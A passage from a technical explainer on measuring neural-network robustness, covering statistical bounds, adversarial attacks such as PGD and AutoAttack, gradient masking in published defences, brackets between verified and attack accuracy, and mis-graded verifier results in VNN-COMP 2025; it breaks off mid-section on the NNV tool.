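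An estimate that is never negative and is correct on average is unlikely to be far too high, which would be the safe kind of error. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds twenty times the true value in at most 5% of runs. If importance sampling returns a failure probability of one in a million, a user can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true probability is at least one in 20 million. This could refute a developer's claim that failures are rarer than that, but it doesn't support a claim that they are rare.

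**Standard errors.** People often attach a standard error to an estimate to show its precision. For a failing share p estimated from n samples, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so if no sample fails, both the estimate and its standard error are zero. The tester from the previous section, with 69,000 samples and no failures, would report "0 ± 0", although the binomial bound still allows a failing share of up to 0.01%. The two differ because the standard error depends on variation among the results, which is zero here, while the binomial bound uses the number of samples. Wu and Hilton note that a sample average of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

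**Repeated runs.** Running a method several times shows how much its results vary, but they can all be wrong in the same way. On Goodfellow's staircase, CLEVER would return its maximum score every time. On Network C, ten runs of multilevel splitting would all return zero about 78% of the time. The same problem occurred with trained networks in the language-model experiments. When Parulekar and Liu repeated the estimates for the same token, the results varied little compared with the errors across tokens. More runs would not correct some of the severe underestimates, which they traced to the distribution they had assumed for the activations.

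Testing a method on properties with known answers is more informative. Multilevel splitting found counterexamples for all 172 collision properties that had one. If these were a random sample from a larger set of such properties, the binomial bound would give 95% confidence that the method misses at most 1.7% of that set. But all 172 concern one network with six inputs, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on an image classifier or a language model. Such a bound for a large network would require many similar networks with known answers, and exact verifiers cannot provide those answers at that size.

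## Attacks that find nothing

Many researchers who propose a defence attack the network on each test image and report the attack accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and on which the attack finds no counterexample. They neither bound nor estimate the share of inputs that fail.

A counterexample proves that a network is not robust around the image tested, but a search that finds none leaves the question open. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that gets past a defence, while the defender has to show that no method can.

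Attack accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Every image that an attack removes has a counterexample, but some of the remaining images may have one too. Adding another attack can only lower the number. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran four attacks on a CIFAR-10 network built by Xiao and colleagues. Individually, the attacks gave accuracies of 79.3%, 40.0%, 32.3% and 20.4%. Counting an image as lost if any of the four succeeded gave 18.5%. All five figures are correct upper bounds, although the first equals the network's accuracy without any attack.

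### Projected gradient descent

The most widely used attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works like the gradient search on Network B. It needs a loss, a number that rises as the network does worse on the correct class. If every pixel value may change by up to epsilon, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
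3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project the result back into the perturbation set, by resetting any value that has moved more than epsilon from the original or left the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then start again from another random point.

Small deviations from this recipe can make the attack useless. Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient, so every value moves by the full step however small the gradient is. Hu and colleagues left out the sign when they tested a defence that detects adversarial examples. Without it, the image hardly changes when the network is confident, because the gradient can be 0.00001 or smaller. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues noticed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that this attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one common loss and over 32% with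 another, although the two success rates usually differ by only a few percentage points. With a correct PGD and a further search step, they reduced the defended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0% without the detector rejecting any altered images.

### How a correct attack can miss

Even a correctly programmed PGD can fail because the loss is flat. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With two classes,

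p = 1/(1 + e^(−margin)),

and the loss changes with the margin at a rate of 1 − p. At a margin of 1, this rate is 0.27. Now multiply both class scores by 200. The network still makes the same decision on every input, but the margin is 200 and the rate is about 10⁻⁸⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic this becomes zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, where almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. Simply dividing the scores by a constant gave PGD useful gradients again. They also designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale:

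loss = −(correct class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. An improved version of PGD left 79.7% of images unbroken with cross-entropy and 44.5% with the new loss.

Gradients can also be large but misleading. Xiao and colleagues' network from the four-attack example keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. They designed it to deprive attackers of useful gradients. When the input moves slightly, different outputs become the largest and the loss jumps, so the gradient at one point describes only a tiny neighbourhood. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step of their attack. For a network that Xiao and colleagues had also trained against attacks, accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Croce and Hein's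 18.5% may be for a slightly different version, since the claim they quote is 52.4%.

An attack with too few steps can stop long before it has found the worst input. Pang and colleagues trained a group of networks to disagree with one another and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.01. Their PGD took ten steps of a tenth of epsilon each, so a pixel value that started at one end of its range could not even reach the other end. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack bit by bit:

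| Change, added to the ones above it | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three tries per image | 7% |
| A second attack, which starts at a misclassified image and moves towards the original | 5% |
| More runs of the second attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Running the attack for more than 250 steps made no difference. Someone who stopped there would have seen a stable figure of 10% and might have taken it for the true one. A stable result shows only that more steps of the same attack will find nothing new, and a different attack may still find more.

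An attack can also fail because its loss rewards the wrong thing, even if its search is perfect. Yin and colleagues trained one detector per class and classified an image by the detector with the highest score. Their attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but raising every detector's score by the same amount also increases this loss, without changing the classification. Tramèr and colleagues aimed at one wrong class at a time and also lowered the competing scores, which reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%. They think a much larger reduction is unlikely, partly because doubling the steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point. They acknowledge that for a defence without a proof, such a judgement always rests on experiments.

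### Two re-evaluations of published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine argued, without proof, that their methods withstood an attacker who knew the network and its weights. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking in which the design of the defence leaves gradient attacks without a useful direction. The designers had not always intended this.

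The attackers needed three main techniques. For steps without a usable gradient, such as rounding, they used the gradient of a smooth substitute, as in the corrected version of CLEVER. If a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. If a defence ran so many computations in a row that the gradient vanished or exploded, they searched over a different set of variables. These techniques got past six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Some of the changes were drastic:

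| Defence | Claimed accuracy | Re-measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| The strongest of several image transformations (ImageNet) | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which replaces the image with a more probable one nearby (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet, images classified correctly without an attack) | 32.8% | 0% |

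Both methods that survived used adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attack has altered. One of them, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training did worse, probably because its designers trained it against a weak attack.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of masked gradients:

- An attack with one step beats an attack with many.
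- Attacks that don't use gradients beat attacks that do.
- Attacks with no limit on the change still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds counterexamples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger epsilon doesn't make attacks more successful.

Each sign is a good reason to distrust a result, but the absence of the signs proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some defences mask gradients without showing these signs.

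Researchers can also misread the signs of gradient masking. Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.5 and took the fall in accuracy as epsilon grew as evidence that their defence did not mask gradients. But with pixel values from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network assigns that grey image a single class, so it can be robust on at most the 10% of test images in that class. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradients numerically unstable. When they removed these operations and used a stronger PGD attack, accuracy at an epsilon of 0.031 was under 5%, compared with the reported 57%.

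This defence was one of thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues took from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. By then, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence, whereas almost none had in 2017. Even so, the team got past all thirteen defences using techniques already in the literature. Twelve of the thirteen groups of designers replied and confirmed the results.

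Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences that each illustrated a different idea, so their success against all thirteen does not give a failure rate for published defences in general. They chose the defences before knowing how the attacks would turn out, and reported every result. Not every defence's accuracy fell to zero. One method mixes each input with other images before classifying it. Its designers had reported about 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues measured 43.9%. The same network without the mixing scored 42.5%, so almost all of the remaining robustness came from the network rather than the defence.

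### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning for each defence. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds:

- PGD with cross-entropy and an automatic step size. The first step is twice epsilon. At set checkpoints the program halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and it resumes from the best point so far.
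- The same PGD with the loss that ignores scale, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that leads to a different class.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses only the network's scores, never its gradients.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than reported for all but one. The median drop was about four percentage points, but 13 models fell by more than 10 points and eight of those by more than 30. The exception differed from its reported accuracy by 0.03 points, and its designers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models, all of which scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

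Wang and Zhang had reported 66.9% for a CIFAR-10 network, compared with the 47.0% that Madry and colleagues reported for theirs. Under AutoAttack, the first network dropped to 26.9% and the second to 44.0%, which reversed their ranking. A standard attack is useful mainly because it makes results comparable. If each team attacks its own defence with its own settings, a higher number may just mean a weaker attack.

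The results also show why a single attack is a poor test. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD with cross-entropy found no adversarial example for 89.5% of the images, while the version with the other loss found one for every image. On some networks, FAB did as much as 59 points worse than the best attack, and Square Attack as much as 70 points worse, yet Square Attack was the strongest of the four on handwritten digits.

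RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 defended models and listed two figures for each, the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy under any known attack. If another attack has done better than AutoAttack, the second figure is lower and is the one to use. The same paper proposes having a program choose the combination of attacks instead of fixing it by hand.

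A standard attack can still be the wrong one for a particular model. Tramèr and colleagues tested four of the same defences as Croce and Hein, and on two of them AutoAttack succeeded only partly where their own attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many defences that reject suspicious inputs, because an attacker has to fool the detector as well as the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. A fixed public test may make such defences more likely even without bad intentions, since researchers keep the designs that score well. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test.

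The most direct evidence that strong attacks can miss counterexamples comes from those planted in SoundnessBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. Zimmermann and colleagues had also planted counterexamples in 2022, but to find out which attacks were too weak to trust.

A low attack success rate on a language model is the same grade of evidence, because it shows only that the attacks the testers tried rarely worked.

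### Counterexamples that may not be errors

A successful attack refutes the robustness claim as written, but the claim may require the wrong thing. For example, some handwritten zeros look a lot like sixes. If a small change to such an image makes the network switch from 0 to 6, the attack succeeds even though a person might accept either answer.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, estimated how often counterexamples are false positives. They ran α,β-CROWN on three networks for digits and three for CIFAR-10, and showed each counterexample to a panel of other classifiers, nine for digits and thirteen for CIFAR-10. They called a counterexample a false positive if at least about 30% of the panel agreed with the label the network gave it. Across all the networks and values of epsilon they tried, 190 of 3,320 counterexamples for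 digits (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 for CIFAR-10 (3.4%) met this criterion. The paper's headline rates, 6.9% and 1.95%, match only the first network of each type.

Classifiers are a doubtful substitute for people because they can share the weaknesses of the network under test, so Afzal and colleagues checked the results for one digit network by hand. They judged 13 of the 48 counterexamples that the panel had labelled ambiguous to be real errors, and 44 of the 647 that it had labelled errors to be ambiguous. That makes 79 of the 695 ambiguous, or 11.4%, although the paper gives 12.86%. The panel had labelled fewer than half of those 79 correctly.

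They then relaxed the property to allow any label that the panel accepted for the original image. This raised the number of properties α,β-CROWN could prove for the digit networks from 1,572 to 1,682. Whether the extra proofs are useful depends on the panel, because a wrong label on its list would cause real errors to be counted as correct. Even by the hand count, almost nine in ten counterexamples were genuine mistakes, so ambiguity explains only a small part of these networks' failures.

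A perturbation set can also be too large. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Jacobsen and colleagues showing that changing 25 pixels of a handwritten digit can make people read it as a different digit. A network that kept its original answer on such an image would count as robust but be wrong. One of the thirteen defences had a claimed accuracy of over 75% against changes to 55 pixels, which Tramèr and colleagues thought improbable for any defence. Their attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

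## Bracketing true robust accuracy

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which no counterexample exists. An attack gives an upper limit on this share. A sound verifier gives a lower limit, because every input that it proves is robust, although some robust inputs may lack a proof. Together the two methods bracket the number that nobody can usually compute:

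verified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

The width of the bracket is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly but for which the attack found no counterexample and the verifier found no proof of robustness.

### An example with 1,000 images

Suppose a network classifies 720 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack finds counterexamples for 210 of the 720, and a verifier proves that 430 are robust. That leaves 80 images undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between 43.0%, if none of the 80 is robust, and 51.0%, if all of them are.

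Assuming that the undecided images resemble the others is not a sound way to narrow this range. Of the 640 images that the two methods settled, 67% were robust. Applying that proportion to the 80 undecided images would count 54 of them as robust and give a robust accuracy of 48.4%, but there is no reason to expect the same proportion among images that neither method could settle. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, which introduced the verifier MIPVerify, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) found that a PGD attack was far more likely to miss a counterexample when the nearest one lay close to epsilon.

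True robust accuracy on these 1,000 images is certain to lie between 43.0% and 51.0%. If the images are a sample from a larger population, such as all the photographs a product will receive, each end of that range also has a sampling error of about three percentage points at 95% confidence, which widens the range to roughly 40% to 54%. Testing 10,000 images would cut the sampling error to about one point but leave the undecided share at around 8%. Giving the verifier more time would reduce the undecided share but not the sampling error.

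### Conditions for a valid bracket

The two numbers have to describe the same thing, which is easy to get wrong when they come from different papers or different programs.

- **Network.** Both methods must run on the same weights and the same preprocessing.
- **Perturbation set.** Both must use the same distance and epsilon. A mismatch does no harm if the verifier covers more than the stated set or the attack searches less of it, since this can only widen the bracket. If the verifier covers less, its proofs may not apply.
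- **Test inputs.** Both shares must come from the same images, with misclassified images counted as failures in both. In the example, the verifier proved 59.7% of the correctly classified images. Set beside an attack accuracy of 51.0% of all images, this would look like a contradiction.
- **Arithmetic.** A proof about the network in exact arithmetic and a counterexample that works only after rounding can both be correct.
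- **Soundness.** The verifier must in fact be sound, since a bug can raise the lower limit above the true value.

If a verifier proves an image robust and an attack breaks the same image, at least one of these conditions has failed. The next step is to run the network on the counterexample. If the input lies inside the perturbation set and the margin is clearly negative, the verifier has a bug or analysed a different network. If the margin is within rounding error of zero, rounding may explain the conflict.

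Totals seldom reveal such a conflict. In the example, all 210 broken images could be among the 430 that the verifier proved, and the report would still show 43.0% and 51.0%. To find the overlap, researchers must run the verifier even on images the attack has already broken and record both results for each image. They often skip those images to save time. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which introduced the splitting method behind α,β-CROWN, compares verifiers on seven networks without running them on images that PGD had broken. No image in that comparison could be both proven and broken, so agreement between the two columns is not evidence that a verifier is sound.

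Researchers also have to decide how to count a problem when verifiers disagree. In the competition, a counterexample that passes the organisers' check overrules a proof. König did the reverse in his comparison of eight verifiers and counted disputed problems as proven. Some of the verifiers do not return counterexamples by default, so he had nothing to check. His choice is understandable, but a false proof would then raise the lower bound on robust accuracy.

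### Why a smoothed classifier needs its own attack

The certified accuracy reported in papers on randomized smoothing is not comparable with the base network's accuracy under attack, because it describes the smoothed classifier. In the earlier example, where the base network is wrong only inside a tiny disc, an attack on the base network finds a point in the disc, but the smoothed classifier's certificate is still true. If every test image had such a disc nearby, certified accuracy would be 100% and the base network's accuracy under attack would be 0%, and both figures would be correct.

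To bracket the robust accuracy of a smoothed classifier, the attacker has to target the majority vote. At each candidate input, the attacker draws noisy copies and counts the image as broken only if a statistical test shows that another class has the most votes. The attack must also use the same distance as the certificate, usually Euclidean. Both bounds then have a small chance of error.

### Brackets on small networks

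Tjeng and colleagues were the first to make the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy meet for classifiers of handwritten digits. They gave their solver up to 1,200 seconds per image, and for five combinations of network and epsilon it found a proof or a counterexample for every test image. The table compares the resulting exact values, which depend on the solver's rounding, with the bounds from PGD and the best earlier proof methods for the same networks. It shows accuracies converted from the error rates that Tjeng and colleagues report.

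| Network and epsilon | Earlier proofs | True robust accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| Convolutional, 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| Convolutional, 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| Convolutional, 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |
| Two hidden layers, 0.1 | 84.59% | 90.26% | 90.97% |

The bounds from the proofs were further from the true robust accuracy than the attack's estimate in all five rows. But the attack still overstated the network's robustness by almost ten points at an epsilon of 0.4, and its error grew steadily with epsilon.

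On larger networks the solver ran out of time on some images. For a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs to be easy to verify, the bracket at 8/255 was 22.40% to 22.71%. For a digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs, trained with a method based on semidefinite bounds, it was 69.19% to 85.64%. The number of ReLUs alone is therefore a poor guide to the width of the bracket.

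### The same networks, better proofs

Later work shows how much a gap can shrink when only the verifier improves. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) added cutting planes to the method from *Beta-CROWN*, and both papers report results on the same seven networks, most of them adversarially trained. Each figure covers 200 images, so one image changes it by half a percentage point. The table shows four of the networks, with an epsilon of 0.3 for digits and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

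| Network | CROWN, no splitting | β-CROWN, 2021 | With cutting planes, 2022 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0% | 70.5% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 35.5% | 44.0% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 63.5% |

Averaged over all seven networks, the gap between proofs and PGD was 30.1 points with plain CROWN, 8.9 points with β-CROWN and 5.1 points with cutting planes. At least 25 of CROWN's 30 points were therefore images that were robust but that CROWN could not prove robust. The digit network, for example, was far from fragile, although CROWN's verified accuracy on it was only 1.0%.

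The verifier with cutting planes had 200 seconds per problem and matched or beat two competing verifiers that had 600, so the second improvement did not come mainly from more computing time.

The gap can also close completely. On a separate set of 1,000 images, *Beta-CROWN* reports 24.8% for both the proofs and the attack on one CIFAR-10 residual network, so the network's true robust accuracy on those images is 24.8%. In the same comparison, the true robust accuracy of a digit classifier with eight layers of 100 units was only narrowed to between 62.0% and 82.0%.

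### How training changes the gap

Some training methods penalise a network for being hard to verify, while adversarial training only teaches it to resist attacks. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compared both kinds on one network design with carefully tuned settings. They used the verifier MN-BaB, which combines branch and bound with constraints on several units at once. These are their results for CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 2/255:

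| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Verified accuracy | Attack accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (IBP) | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 0.11 |
| Interval bounds on a small box around an attack's result (SABR) | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 1.95 |
| Weighted mix of attack loss and interval loss (MTL-IBP) | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 3.28 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% | about 72 |

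Across all six verification-friendly methods tested, the gap widens as accuracy without an attack rises. Training purely on interval bounds produces a network whose robust accuracy can be determined almost exactly, but the network gets a third of ordinary images wrong. Adversarial training produces a much more accurate network, but the verifier could prove almost nothing about it.

One reason a bracket may stay open is the number of unstable units, on which a verifier may have to split. Tjeng and colleagues measured this on two digit classifiers of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLUs. In the network trained to be verifiable, about 121 units per image were possibly unstable, and the solver needed 3.5 seconds on average. In the adversarially trained network, the figures were 546 units and 136 seconds. The first network's bracket closed at 95.62%, while the second's stayed open between 92.79%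 and 95.79%, so we can't tell which network is more robust.

Fewer unstable units also help the attacker, because the gradient at one point then describes a larger neighbourhood. Mao and colleagues consistently found fewer unstable units in networks trained to be verifiable than in adversarially trained ones, at the epsilon used in training. Training for verifiability may therefore bring both the verified lower bound and the attack's upper bound closer to the true robust accuracy.

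The "about 0%" in the table is a rough estimate. MN-BaB verified none of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each, and the team stopped there. Running all 10,000 images to that limit one after another would have taken almost four months. If the ten images are treated as a random sample, verified accuracy could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, by the binomial bound from the section on failing shares. A stronger verifier might also verify more images, as happened on the smaller adversarially trained networks above, where cutting planes narrowed the gap to 1.5 points in one case.

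Two networks can be ranked with certainty only if the lower limit of one is above the upper limit of the other. At 2/255, the adversarially trained network's bracket contains MTL-IBP's, so they cannot be ranked from the table. The adversarially trained network is probably more robust, because strong attacks have usually reduced the measured robust accuracy of networks trained this way by only a few points, but this has not been proven. A user who needs a guarantee for individual images would still have to choose MTL-IBP.

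Other comparisons in CTBENCH are firmer:

- On digits at an epsilon of 0.3, a verification-friendly method called TAPS has a verified accuracy of 93.95%, and PGD training has an attack accuracy of 93.83%. The TAPS network is therefore more robust on this test set, although the difference is only 12 images in 10,000 and a new sample could reverse it.
- On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SABR has a verified accuracy of 35.34% and PGD training an attack accuracy of 35.93%. The adversarially trained network can be ahead by at most 0.6 points, although it is 26 points more accurate on images without an attack.
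- A newer form of adversarial training, EDAC, has an attack accuracy of 42.48% at 8/255, well above that of any verifiable network in the comparison. Its verified accuracy is again about zero.

Comparing verified accuracies across papers is riskier than comparing them within one. Mao and colleagues point out that researchers often quote earlier results obtained with a different verifier and time limit, so a newer training method may appear better because of a newer verifier. Tuning also matters, as their version of interval training reached 55.99%, compared with the 52.85% its designers reported.

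A network trained to be provably robust can still have a wide bracket. The two CIFAR-10 networks in Kaulen's timeout experiment, reported in 2026, had brackets 6.6 and 14.3 points wide, compared with at most 3.3 points for the verification-friendly methods in the table.

### Which side is looser

For networks of ordinary design, the lower bound from proofs has usually been further from the true robust accuracy than the upper bound from attacks. The exact results on digits and the progress from CROWN to cutting planes both suggest this. However, the progress to cutting planes could only show improvement in the proofs, because *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* reports the same PGD figures as the 2021 paper. A stronger attack might have lowered the upper bounds as well.

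For networks that mask their gradients, the attack gives the looser bound, sometimes by tens of percentage points, as with the re-evaluated defences in the previous section. On the SoundnessBench problems with planted counterexamples, the true value equals the lower bound.

One practical way to find out which bound is further off for a particular network is to exactly verify a smaller network with the same design and training. This helps only if the small network resembles the large one, and the table for digits suggests that the answer may not carry over even to a different epsilon.

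The other is to run both methods for longer on the undecided images. Each new proof raises the lower limit, and each new counterexample reduces the upper limit. In the example with 1,000 images, suppose a day of extra computation settles 50 of the 80 undecided images, with 45 proofs and five counterexamples. The bracket shrinks to between 47.5% and 50.5%, mostly because of the proofs. The remaining 30 images may still behave differently from these 50, since both methods have now failed to settle them twice.

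Running several verifiers can help more than giving one verifier more time. A proof from any sound verifier counts, so the lower limit is the share of images that at least one of them proves robust. For the digit classifier with the bracket from 69.19% to 85.64%, an earlier verifier had certified 372 images on which MIPVerify timed out. Including them raises the lower limit to 72.91%.

Three verifiers running on graphics processors together produced proofs for 102 of König's 2,500 CIFAR-10 problems, which used ReLU networks and an epsilon of 0.012, but no problem had a proof from all three. A single unsound verifier would make this combined total unreliable.

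### The same bracket for one image

Proofs and attacks also bracket the robust radius of a single image, the largest epsilon at which no counterexample exists. The largest epsilon a verifier can prove is a lower bound, and the distance to the nearest known counterexample is an upper bound. Li and colleagues judged the radii from DeepPAC and PROVERO against this bracket.

Loose proofs can put verified accuracy far below true robust accuracy. On small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best lower limit from an incomplete verifier was less than half the true radius when every pixel could change. If a network's test images had true radii a little above 0.1, such a verifier would prove robustness only up to about 0.05, so verified accuracy at 0.1 would be close to zero while true robust accuracy was close to 100%.

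### When a benchmark leaves out the easy images

The designers of competition benchmarks want problems that separate good verifiers from weak ones, so they often remove images that are easy to settle. This changes the bracket even though the network is the same.

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, note that the image benchmarks in the 2022 competition left out misclassified images. Other benchmarks remove more. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the vision-transformer benchmark excludes every CIFAR-10 image that PGD can break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts or that a method like CROWN can prove robust. For each network, the designers picked 100 of the remaining images at random.

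Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 images, a quick proof method settles 300 of the 430 provable images and a quick attack breaks 200 of the 210 breakable ones. The bracket then depends on which images the benchmark keeps:

| Images in the benchmark | Number | Verified | Not broken | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 43.0% | 51.0% | 8.0% |
| Correctly classified only | 720 | 59.7% | 70.8% | 11.1% |
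| Also without the quick proofs | 420 | 31.0% | 50.0% | 19.0% |
| Also without the quick counterexamples | 220 | 59.1% | 95.5% | 36.4% |

The same 80 images are undecided in every row. The 59.1% verified share in the last row measures how well the verifier handles difficult problems, not the network's verified accuracy. To recover the original bracket, a reader needs to know how many images each filter removed. If a benchmark draws only 100 of the remaining images at random, that adds sampling error.

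Removing images with known counterexamples also removes the best check on soundness. Kaulen and colleagues warn that the vision-transformer benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers for this reason. The 2023 comparison between tools did not detect Marabou's unsound results on that benchmark. The designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark deliberately kept images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the benchmark, so that it might expose a verifier with a serious bug.

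## Cases where one grade was reported as another

A bracket between proofs and attacks assumes that every input counted as proven has a proof behind it. In the cases below, weaker evidence was counted as proof, or readers thought a valid certificate guaranteed more than it did. Sometimes the developers claimed too much, and sometimes they described their evidence accurately but a scoring rule or a reader treated it as stronger. Marabou's perfect result on vision transformers, which Zhou and colleagues recount, is a different kind of error, because Marabou uses a proof method and the error came from a fault in the tool.

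### SobolBox in VNN-COMP 2025

Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar entered SobolBox in the 2025 competition. It runs the network on sampled inputs without analysing its layers. Das (2025), in *BoxRL-NNV*, describes an earlier tool that works in much the same way:

1. Draw 20 sample points per input value, spread evenly over each value's range, and run the network on them.
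2. Start a local search from the most promising points to estimate the lowest and highest value of each output.
3. Pass these estimated ranges to Z3, a logic solver, and ask whether a violation is possible within them. If not, return "holds".
4. Otherwise, check whether any sample violates the property. Return "violated" if one does and "unknown" if none does.

Step 3 applies exact logic to estimated ranges. Its conclusion follows only if those ranges contain every output the network can produce, and ranges found by sampling and local search can be too narrow.

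On Network B, the two-input example with a failing corner, the tool would draw 40 points from the square. The lowest margin among them is 0.5 unless a point lands above s = 1.95, which has a chance of at most about 1.25%. Otherwise, the local search starts where the margin is flat and has no direction to follow. Z3 then receives a lower limit of 0.5 and correctly finds that the margin cannot be zero within that range, so the tool returns "holds" even though the network has a counterexample.

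Das wrote that BoxRL-NNV "verified 20 instances as holds" out of 50 collision-avoidance problems, and that its even sampling gives "stronger guarantees". He overclaimed, because the method does not guarantee that a "holds" answer is right. He did not compare the 20 answers with those of a complete verifier, and left such comparisons to the competition. In his description of SobolBox for the competition, he accurately called its "unsat" answers high-confidence but unsound. The competition format had no separate answer for this grade, so the organisers scored these answers like proofs.

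How well SobolBox did depends on which of the contest's two scorings one reads, the one with an exact check of counterexamples or the one that tolerates a millionth. These are its results in the regular track, from Kaulen and colleagues:

| | Exact check | Tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| "Holds" answers credited as proofs | 1,122 | 740 |
| Place by number of proofs, out of seven tools | 3rd | 6th |
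| Incorrect results | 55 | 437 |
| – on sentence classification (safeNLP) | 21 | 403 |
| – on the 3-SAT benchmark | 33 | 33 |
| – on collision avoidance | 1 | 1 |
| Overall score | 593.3 | 529.0 |

The organisers' count of incorrect results also includes missing counterexamples, where a tool reported a violation without valid evidence. These can't explain the 382 incorrect results that the looser check added, because SobolBox's credited proofs fell by the same number. They may explain the 33 incorrect results on the 3-SAT benchmark. Half of its 100 problems have no counterexample, yet SobolBox received no credit for answering "holds" on any of them. If it had been wrongly answering "holds" on the other half, it would probably have been right on some of the problems without counterexamples.

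On safeNLP, SobolBox appears to have answered "holds" 816 times, but other tools had counterexamples for 403 of these problems, an error rate of 49%. Counterexamples within a millionth of a violation could be due to rounding. However, five other tools each reported violations on between 636 and 647 of the 1,080 problems, and α,β-CROWN proved that the property holds on only 433, so most of the 403 answers were probably wrong even allowing for rounding.

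SobolBox did far better outside safeNLP and the 3-SAT problems, with 327 credited "holds" answers and one incorrect result. A user with a new network could not know whether SobolBox would be as reliable on it.

The organisers told participants about the double scoring in November 2025. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, correctly said that the looser check only swapped the fifth and sixth places. SobolBox finished last either way. But the ranking alone does not show that one tool's incorrect results had risen eightfold.

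### NNV's first place on CIFAR-100

NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, normally computes the set of outputs a network can produce. It also has a conformal mode for larger networks. The organisers accepted answers from this mode too, although the team claims only probabilistic guarantees for them.

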